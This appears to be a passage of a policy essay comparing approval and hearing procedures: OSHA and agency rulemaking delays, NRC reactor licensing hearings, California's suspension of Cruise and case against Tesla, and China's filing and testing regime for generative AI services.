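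Workplace safety provides some of the strongest evidence of delay. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that 58 major standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that GAO found OSHA's process took about 50 percent longer than EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

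OSHA uses a form of hybrid rulemaking, in which objectors can demand a public hearing and courts require substantial evidence. GAO asked officials and outside experts what delayed OSHA's standards, and they named added procedural requirements, strict court review and shifting priorities. This method can identify plausible causes but cannot measure how many years each one added. GAO found no explanation for some delays. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes a GAO official on the scaffold standard, which took 19 years for reasons nobody had documented.

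EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that several experts thought past defeats in court had led OSHA to try to make every standard impossible to overturn. OSHA officials denied this on the grounds that they expected to be sued whatever they did.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory more directly in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They measured how many rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990 and how long each took from proposal to final rule. The average time changed little between the earlier and later periods, although the theory implies that rules should have taken much longer once courts and presidents began to demand more in the 1970s. The department finished most of its rules within a year and the vast majority within two.

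Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied every active federal rule-writing agency between 1983 and 2006. Their statistical model suggested that procedural constraints might speed rules up, although this effect weakened, and could reverse, as a proposal got older. This may be because agencies prepare more thoroughly when they expect more scrutiny and then move quickly once they have published a proposal, which would mean the delay had only moved to an earlier stage.

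Studies of EPA have had broadly similar results. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong's analysis of 150 EPA rules, which found almost no meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took. Lubbers cites Stephen Johnson's finding that, between 2001 and 2005, EPA did not take much longer to complete rules that were subject to the strictest requirements than rules that were not.

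More recently, Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies across all 50 states. Their answers suggested that state agencies still issue numerous rules despite facing many of the same constraints. However, officials may overestimate how productive their own agencies are, and a survey cannot count the rules that agencies never attempted.

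The Interior study has a similar limitation because it measures time only from the proposal. By that measure, click-to-cancel took about nineteen months, but more than three years had already passed between the advance notice and the proposal. An agency may also spend years on research before it publishes anything. A count of all rules includes many minor ones that nobody contests, so a typical rule can be quick even if the few that matter most to an industry take a decade.

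These studies mostly concern notice-and-comment rulemaking, plus any review by courts and the White House. They suggest that an agency can usually finish an ordinary rule within a year or two of proposing it. The FTC's twelve quick rules are consistent with that, and Lubbers does not claim that rulemaking in general has ossified. His evidence and GAO's concern procedures in which opponents can also demand a hearing, and the average times for those range from about four years to more than seven. Nobody has separated the effect of cross-examination from that of the economic analyses or the stricter court review, because the FTC and OSHA have faced several of these at once.

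## Nuclear reactors: hearings held before permission is given

A company that wants to build a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the law requires a hearing before the NRC grants one. A slow hearing costs the company money, but the unbuilt reactor harms nobody in the meantime. Unlike pesticide makers with products already on sale, reactor applicants want fewer and shorter hearings, while their opponents may gain from long ones. Delay can also harm the public by making it wait longer for low-carbon electricity.

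Once a reactor is running, the NRC can let a change to its licence take effect during a hearing if it finds that the change poses no significant hazard, so the company does not always have to wait for the hearing to end.

### The mandatory hearing and the contested hearing

Congress created the mandatory hearing in 1957, requiring one for every reactor construction permit even if nobody objected. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was then promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, and members of Congress thought it licensed reactors with too little openness.

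The statute specifies almost nothing about what should happen at this hearing. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the agency chose to use the hearing as a check on its own staff. After the staff finished their safety and environmental reviews, the five commissioners, or a licensing board acting for them, decided whether the reviews were good enough. Only the applicant and the staff took part. They answered written questions, and their witnesses testified under oath.

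Opponents can request a separate, contested hearing. They must first show standing, meaning that the reactor could affect their own interests, and submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) environmental review. A nearby resident could not get a hearing by arguing that nuclear power is dangerous, but might get one by showing that the company's flood estimate ignored a dam upstream. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to speed up these hearings, says that most contentions are not admitted.

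If a contention is admitted, a board with legal and technical expertise usually hears it. The parties exchange documents, file written testimony and suggest questions for the board to ask the witnesses. The process is closer to a paper hearing than to a courtroom trial, though it normally includes an oral session. The exchange of documents can be extensive, and the applicant for a new reactor at North Anna in Virginia listed 880 in its first disclosure. The losing party can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

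### Thirteen hearings and no changed findings

The best evidence on mandatory hearings comes from *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. It covers 13 hearings held over about 15 years, two for medical isotope plants and the rest for reactors or reactor sites. After the staff finished its review, the NRC took four to seven months to issue the permit or licence, and about five and a half on average.

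None of the hearings led to findings that differed from the staff's. The commissioners added conditions to the licences in two cases, the Vogtle reactors in Georgia and the Summer reactors in South Carolina, mainly because of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

The method probably overstates the delay a little, because the NRC would have needed some time to prepare and issue a licence even without a hearing. Burdick and colleagues also made one adjustment that reduced the measured delay. For two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, they started counting from a revised hearing notice, because consultations and a hurricane had already held up the case. This gave a delay of six months, while counting from the end of the staff's review would have given 17. The laboratory works with reactor developers and exists partly to support nuclear energy, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the dates.

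The unchanged findings are harder to interpret. Staff who expect the commissioners to question them may do more careful work, and that benefit would not appear in a comparison of findings before and after the hearing. Measuring it would require similar permits that the NRC had reviewed without expecting a hearing, and the law did not allow any. The Fukushima conditions suggest another possible benefit. The accident happened in March 2011, five months before the staff finished both reviews, so the hearings gave the commissioners a late chance to respond, though they could presumably have added the conditions without a hearing.

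There is less evidence on contested hearings. According to the NRC, opponents requested hearings on nearly all recent applications for large reactors. The NRC held evidentiary hearings on four of the eight combined licences (covering both construction and operation) it later granted. These figures do not show how often a hearing changed a licence condition, and they leave out applications that companies abandoned.

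### Hearing time and review time

Hearings take up a fairly small part of the time needed to license a reactor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which wants faster licensing for new designs, cites an NRC estimate that a combined licence takes three to four years if the company submits a good application. A six-month mandatory hearing would be between an eighth and a sixth of that time.

A mandatory hearing also adds only modestly to the staff's work compared with the review. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* calculates that it adds 5 to 15 percent to staff hours. For Hermes 1, a reactor planned by the company Kairos, the NRC expected to spend about 1,500 hours preparing for the hearing.

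Turkey Point shows how different kinds of delay can add up. The staff published the main environmental study in October 2016 and finished their safety evaluation in November. A licensing board then held a contested hearing on the company's plan to inject wastewater underground, and ruled in July 2017. The NRC issued a new notice for the mandatory hearing in October 2017 and granted the licences on 12 April 2018. The mandatory hearing took about six of the 17 months after the staff's review, and the contested hearing can account for at most eight.

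Most changes to a reactor design probably happen before any hearing. Developers often talk to the NRC's staff before they apply, and once they have applied, the staff send formal requests for missing information. A company may have to supply more analysis or revise its design before the staff are satisfied. Applications change often enough that opponents frequently file new contentions in response. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines each new reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, told the NRC that the committee had held about 40 meetings on its design, totaling around 440 hours.

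Earlier reviews may explain why the 13 mandatory hearings changed so little. By the time the commissioners saw an application, the staff and the committee had spent years looking for problems, and the applicant had strong reason to fix them.

These discussions are also more open than EPA's talks with pesticide makers were. The NRC holds almost all substantive conversations between its staff and applicants in public meetings. Burdick and colleagues want the NRC to allow private meetings, which they think would be more efficient. That might well save time, but it would be harder for outsiders to learn why a design had changed.

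The agency could fix some of the delay itself. In *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that many of the steps that delay a licence longest come from the NRC's own procedural choices, including the format of its hearings.

### Deadlines from Congress and the president

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, set deadlines for certain combined licences. If a company wants to build an already approved design at or next to an existing reactor site, the NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting the application for review. It has 24 months to complete any hearings and 25 to make a final decision.

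President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which allows 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on whether an existing reactor may keep operating. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* requires the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it recovers. Missing a deadline could therefore cost the agency money, but it would not give the applicant a permit.

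The NRC had already begun to simplify its hearings. In 2024 it decided to hold mandatory hearings for power reactors entirely in writing, starting with Hermes 2, another Kairos project, according to *NRC Approves Simplified Mandatory Hearing Procedures for Reactor and Enrichment Licenses*, a notice reposted by Three Mile Island Alert. After the executive order, it rescinded some of its procedural rules in November 2025, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In April 2026 it dropped mandatory hearings that the statute did not require.

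The biggest change to the mandatory hearing came on 8 June 2026, when the NRC stopped using it to check the staff's finished review. The hearing is now a public meeting near the proposed site, held about 30 days after the agency accepts a complete application. An NRC facilitator runs it. The staff and the applicant can speak for up to an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment or ask questions, in five-minute turns, and can send written comments for another two weeks. The staff take these into account "as appropriate", but the commissioners do not hold another mandatory hearing at the end of the review.

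Contested hearings kept more of their old form but got a new timetable. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting where NRC staff compared the existing process with their proposal.

| Stage | Existing process | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a hearing and ruling on contentions | 5½ months | 4 months or less |
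| Waiting for the evidentiary hearing | A year or more | Little or none |
| Evidentiary hearing and decision | 9 months | 4 to 5 months |

Most of the saving comes from the middle row. Under the old process, the board generally waited for the staff to finish the technical review before it heard evidence, so much of the apparent hearing time was spent waiting for that review. Holding the hearing during the review shortens the contested case, but the permit comes sooner only if the hearing would otherwise have finished after the review.

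The NRC published the final rule on 3 November 2026, and it applies to proceedings announced on or after 3 December. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the agency expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. Its general counsel, Matt Pociask, promised that the contested hearing would never be the step that takes longest, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

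Because of the early start, opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's safety evaluation. If the evaluation later reveals a problem, they can file a new contention, but after a set date they must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made things harder for opponents. One would have stopped non-lawyers from representing organizations, and the other would have made the parties argue the merits of a contention before the board had decided whether to admit it. The NRC also left the rules on standing unchanged and did not raise the basic standard for contentions.

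### Duplication or discipline

Critics have wanted to abolish the mandatory hearing for decades. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed this to Congress in 1974 and the NRC made the same proposal in 2008, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, 2023). The Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that another bill was before Congress by June 2026. The critics argue that the hearing repeats work that hundreds of specialists have already done, and that opponents can raise any real problem in a contested hearing. They add that commissioners who want to understand an application can ask for a briefing during the review.

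Defenders reply that the hearing disciplines the staff and gives the public its only formal voice in licensing. The second claim is weak for the mandatory hearing, because members of the public could not speak at it. They could be heard formally at a contested hearing, but only if they had standing and an admissible contention. The new public meeting is open to far more people, but a speaker there cannot make the NRC produce evidence or rule on an objection. In March 2026 the agency asked whether it should replace contested hearings with a form of notice-and-comment. Under that option, people with standing would have received a decision on their comments without having to get a contention admitted. The final rule kept the contested hearing.

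The argument about discipline is stronger. The NRC says the original reason for the mandatory hearing disappeared in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the job of promoting nuclear power to a different agency. But the 2025 executive order directs the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, which brings back part of the conflict that worried Congress in 1957.

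The hearing was also easier to call redundant when the other checks were strong. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. In November the NRC published a rule limiting the advisory committee to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Burdick and colleagues had cited the committee's work as one reason the mandatory hearing was unnecessary, although they wanted to narrow that work too.

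About half a year is still a long time to delay every permit in order to keep the staff careful. The commissioners could get some of the same benefit by questioning the staff in public during the review, when an applicant can still change its design without that delay.

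## Automated driving in California: suspension first or hearing first

A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run driverless cars in California. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. It did this to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

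Around the same time, the DMV was pursuing Tesla for calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In that case the hearing came first, in July 2025, and Tesla kept "Autopilot" in its California marketing until the following winter.

### Permits and how to lose them

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must obtain them in that order. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000. The company must also write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

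Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the federal approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration only encourages companies to publish safety assessments, and it does not approve or comment on them. The DMV will evaluate each safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, a phrase the rules leave undefined. All this fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of an approval regime. (Robotaxi companies also answer to the state's Public Utilities Commission.)

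A company must get new approval before making certain changes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new deployment rules, lists seven such changes, including moving into a new area, driving at different hours and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For most cars, each application to make one of these changes requires another 25,000 miles of testing.

In 2023, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* normally required the DMV to give 30 days' written notice to suspend a deployment permit. But the DMV could act immediately for any of six reasons, such as a company misrepresenting safety information or cars performing so badly that the DMV judged them unsafe for the public. For test cars, the Code's *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit* obliged the DMV to suspend the permit immediately if road safety required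 it.

The hearing rules for deployment permits also depended on which route the DMV took. Under California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, a company that received 30 days' notice could insist on a hearing before the suspension began. If the DMV did not finish in time, the company could keep operating until it did. After an immediate suspension, the company had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV had to hold one within 21 days of the request. The cars stayed off the road in the meantime, and the company bore the burden of proof at the hearing, where it had to "show cause" why the suspension should end. In either case, the DMV's director or a staff member chosen by the director presided.

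### Cruise: 22 days

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. It then tried to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. An executive's emailed summary of the crash did not mention the dragging, according to Vice's *Cruise exec omitted pedestrian dragging in summary of self-driving car incident*. The DMV said the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

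The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave both the cars' performance and the misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers. Cruise could legally run driverless taxis for the 22 days between the dragging and the order, and the DMV might have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging from the start.

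Cruise had until about 29 October to request a hearing on its deployment permit, and the hearing would have taken place by 19 November. For the testing permit, the California Code of Regulations' *Demand for Hearing* allowed 60 days to make the request. It is not clear whether Cruise requested either hearing. It hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators and an engineering firm to find the cause of the crash.

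In their January 2024 report, copied on Dan Luu's website, the lawyers called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" by some of Cruise's leaders and employees. They also partly supported Cruise's account of the meetings. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self-driving taxi accident*, they thought a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, but they still blamed Cruise for not telling the officials about the dragging.

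Cruise had commissioned this report, and Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, notes two other limits. The lawyers published it while still reviewing documents, and they could not interview some employees, partly because of layoffs after the suspension.

A hearing with witnesses could have tested the competing accounts of the meeting. But if the DMV had needed to settle that dispute before suspending, the taxis would have stayed on the road in the meantime. The DMV also had a reason to suspend that did not depend on the meeting, because nobody disputed that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet.

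The Public Utilities Commission had its own case against Cruise over what the company told regulators. Cruise offered to settle on 5 January 2024. A week later, according to a Cruise filing, the judge told the company to file for approval of the settlement and attach the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise also published the report, so outsiders could read it while the settlement was awaiting approval. Outsiders had no comparable document when EPA negotiated pesticide labels in private.

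Cruise also settled federal cases about its crash reporting later that year. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It is hard to know how much the suspension contributed to that decision, but it had no end date and left Cruise with high expenses and little income from driverless rides in its home state.

### Tesla: a hearing after years of advertising

Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. Both features need an alert human driver. The DMV objected to advertising that began in May 2021, including a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

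Because Tesla's cars were not autonomous, the DMV could not suspend a driverless-car permit as it had with Cruise. Instead, it filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations to November 2023, but Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) dates them to 2022. The later date may refer to an amended version.

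Tesla used the DMV's slowness as a defence, claiming that it had relied on the agency's "implicit approval" because officials had known about the names for years and done nothing (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. At the hearing, its lawyer said Tesla had always made clear that drivers must supervise the features.

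The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025 before Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge from a separate state office. On 20 November she proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV, which made the final decision, accepted her finding on 16 December that the names were misleading but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) and other news reports gave the period as 90 days.

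Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. It now dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that the DMV would not suspend the company's licences. The accusations may have been enough to prompt the first change, although Tesla faced other pressure at the time, including private lawsuits. Getting Tesla to drop "Autopilot" took a threat to stop its sales in the state, with a deadline.

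Tesla complied, but in a filing dated 13 February it asked a state court to overturn the decision and restore its right to use both names. Tesla says nobody could buy the features without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* adds that Tesla accuses the DMV of never proving that the names misled consumers. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

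That argument has helped Tesla elsewhere. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court recently stopped a group of customers from suing together over "Full Self-Driving" because they had not shown that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website. A regulator may not need such proof, because under the DMV's 2026 rules a term counts as advertising a car as autonomous if it would probably make "a reasonably prudent person" believe the car is autonomous.

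### What the two cases can be compared on

| | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the conduct to the effect | 22, from the collision | About 1,740, from the May 2021 advertising |
| Days from the formal accusation to the effect | 0 | About 820, or at least 1,140 if the accusation dates from 2022 |
| Burden of proof | On Cruise, to show why the suspension should end | On the DMV, to prove its accusation |
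| What the firm could do meanwhile | Run driverless taxis until the order, then test only with safety drivers | Sell cars and advertise "Autopilot" |
| How it ended | Settlements, then the owner stopped funding robotaxis | Tesla changed both names, kept its licences and sued |

(The Tesla figures count to 17 February 2026, when the DMV confirmed that the company had complied.)

A regulator can hold a hearing first without the two-year delay in the table. Tesla's hearing took five days, and the judge needed about four months to write her decision. The rest was mostly waiting, some of which may reflect the DMV's priorities or the lawyers' preparation. The driverless-car rules also provided a much faster way to hold a hearing first. If the DMV had given Cruise 30 days' notice, it could have held a hearing within that time, and the suspension might have come only a month or two later than it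 did.

The dangers were also very different. Cruise's car had badly injured someone, and another car with the same software might have done so again the next day. That is close to the kind of harm that justifies an emergency suspension of a pesticide. Tesla's names for its technology were a less direct danger. The DMV argued that they led drivers to rely on it too much. Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) notes that in 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, but one verdict cannot show how many drivers the names misled.

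The penalties also differed in scale. Suspending Cruise's permits stopped its driverless cars but still let it test with drivers. Suspending Tesla's dealer licence would have stopped all its sales in California for a month, including to buyers with no interest in Autopilot. A regulator has good reason to hold a hearing before doing that to a large carmaker, and to prefer a change of name if the company will agree to one. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance".

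### The 2026 rules

The new rules give the DMV options besides a full suspension. It can reduce the number of cars a company runs, restrict where or when they drive, or require a person on board. Its action against Cruise in 2023 was similar to the last option, since it left in place the permit for testing with safety drivers. Smaller restrictions do less damage if the DMV is wrong, so it may be willing to impose them earlier.

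The DMV can now revoke a deployment permit immediately as well as suspend it. The old rules allowed an immediate suspension if the cars' performance showed they were unsafe, but the new ones require an "imminent hazard", which may be harder to establish. Misrepresenting safety information is still a separate ground for immediate action. The rules also no longer require the company to "show cause" at the hearing after an immediate suspension. The state's general law on hearings applies to whatever the rules do not cover, so the DMV may now have to justify its order.

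The DMV also has stronger ways to get information after a crash. It can ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, although in Cruise's case that footage would have ended before the dragging began. It can also issue a separate notice demanding other video and a full description of the incident, with a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. A company that fails to respond, or sends misleading information, can lose its permit after 30 days' notice.

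These rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge them in court, and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

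## China's filing system for generative AI

In China, a company needs clearance from internet regulators before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The rules require only a "filing" (*bei'an*), a word that suggests sending in papers for the record, but officials made it work like a permit by declining to accept a filing until the service satisfied them. By 31 October 2026 they had accepted filings for 1,245 services.

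### How a filing became a permit

The duty comes from the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), often called the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 2 covers services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

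The CAC published a draft of these rules on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and issued the final version on 13 July, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). That took three months, while even the FTC's quick notice-and-comment rules averaged more than nine. The comments led the CAC to narrow the rules, which in draft had applied to more than public-facing services, and to impose fewer duties.

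The final measures also narrowed the filing duty. Article 6 of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have made companies submit a security assessment to the CAC "before using generative AI products to provide services to the public". Article 17 of the final measures requires an assessment and a filing only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and it does not explicitly require either before launch.

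On paper, then, the regulators had stepped back from prior approval, but they brought it back through how they handled filings. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes registration as a light duty that firms could at first meet after launch. Regulators later began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". Loesel is a policy analyst arguing against a similar review in the United States, and he cites no interviews with Chinese firms, so his article is more reliable on the outline than on the details. If he is right, the system fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of an approval regime.

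### Question banks and pass marks

Companies assess their own services against a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

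The company first prepares three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000, designed to draw out 31 kinds of bad answers. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the service must refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it must answer. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The company must update all three banks at least once a month.

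Testers then draw samples from the banks and from the data used to train the model.

| What the testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90 percent in each |
| Refusals of banned questions | 300 | At least 95 percent |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 300 | At most 5 percent |
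| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent clean |
| Training data, judged by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent clean |

A service can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are bad and it answers 15 of 300 questions that it should have refused.

Near the pass mark, the result depends partly on which questions happen to come up. A service that gives clean answers exactly 90 percent of the time would fail a 1,000-question test nearly half the time, while one that gives clean answers 92 percent of the time would pass about 99 tests in 100. A company that knew exactly how officials would judge each answer would therefore need only a small margin of safety.

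The standard also has demanding rules on training data, such as requiring companies to get people's consent before using their personal information. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that officials can fully enforce the stricter parts when Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

### From the provincial office to the public list

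Companies usually have to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company files its algorithm with the national CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The national CAC completes the second filing and announces the service on a public list. An app that only calls a model already on the list can register with the local office instead. Once online, an app must show users the name and number of the model it uses.

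The list has grown faster each year. It had 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. Companies added 446 in 2025, or about 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) puts the total at 796 by the end of February 2026, which implies that growth slowed in January and February. The pace then more than doubled to about 53 a month between March and August, and rose to 67 a month in September and October.

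The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the newest total of 1,245 filed services, plus 955 apps and features registered locally. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions that these figures do not count models or companies.

A crackdown may explain part of the increase. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misconduct in AI, including failure to file. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, so the figure does not show how many products had not been filed. It does suggest that many companies launched products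 before complying with the rules. During the campaign, Huawei added a check on filings to its app store. Such checks make it harder for companies to reach users without a filing number, whatever Article 17 requires on timing.

### Private exchanges with officials

Outsiders know little about what happens between a company's application and its appearance on the list. The CAC announces the services it has accepted but does not publish how many it turned away or when each company applied. The 133 services it accepted in September and October might have waited six weeks or a year.

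Only the algorithm filing has a clear legal timetable. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms give officials 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain what is missing from an incomplete one. The Interim Measures set no such limit for the generative AI filing.

Apple's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell how long a review takes. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but Apple Intelligence joined the Chinese list only on 15 July 2026. Apple also needed a Chinese partner and faced trade tensions between the two governments, so the review may have taken only a small part of those 21 months. Six other services that run on phones, including Huawei's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's, completed their filings in the same announcement. Seven separate reviews are unlikely to have ended together by chance, so the CAC probably decided first how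 to treat the whole category, and the fastest applicant may have had to wait for that decision. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that in November Apple completed a further filing for its tablets and laptops.

A company can at least ask for advice on its filing. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives a telephone number for advice and for submitting filings in Beijing, which had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, about a quarter of the national total. These conversations are private, like EPA's talks with pesticide makers over labels, and there is no public file summarizing them.

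A company that officials turn down may have little to appeal against. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an agency that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. But a filing is not formally a licence, so a company cannot count on either. Officials with doubts can also ask for more changes and leave the filing open instead of refusing it, which keeps the product off the market without giving the company a decision to challenge.

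Officials seem to pay less attention to a service once it is on the list. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important model update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. Developers update their models much more often than that, so most new versions probably reach users without another official review. California's robotaxi rules are stricter about changes.

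### Clear pass marks and unclear judgments

The system looks fairly predictable for a company with an ordinary product, which can read the pass marks in advance and run the tests itself. The aspartame panel had no comparable numbers to guide it. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list needs only a local registration. Companies that take the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the standard that contains them.

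These numbers are weak because someone has to decide which answers are bad. The 31 risks include "harming the national image" and spreading "false and harmful information", and two reasonable testers could disagree about many answers under either heading. A company that guesses wrong may lose months of sales to a rival already on the list. It therefore has good reason to make its service more cautious than the standard requires, and might choose a margin much larger than two percentage points.

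The limit on refusals restrains the crudest over-compliance, where a chatbot declines to discuss anything political, but it does little about evasive answers. If a user asks a permitted question about a famine or a protest and the chatbot replies with two bland sentences of official history, the reply is not a refusal and probably contains none of the 31 risks, so it would not count against the service.

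There is little direct evidence on how far companies go beyond what the rules require. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, finds that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and run. That is consistent with over-compliance, but also with companies doing only what the rules require. A better test would compare a company's Chinese service with its foreign one on questions that the standard allows. Even then, some of the difference might come from fear of punishment after launch, which would remain if China abolished the filing.

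### What the tests measure

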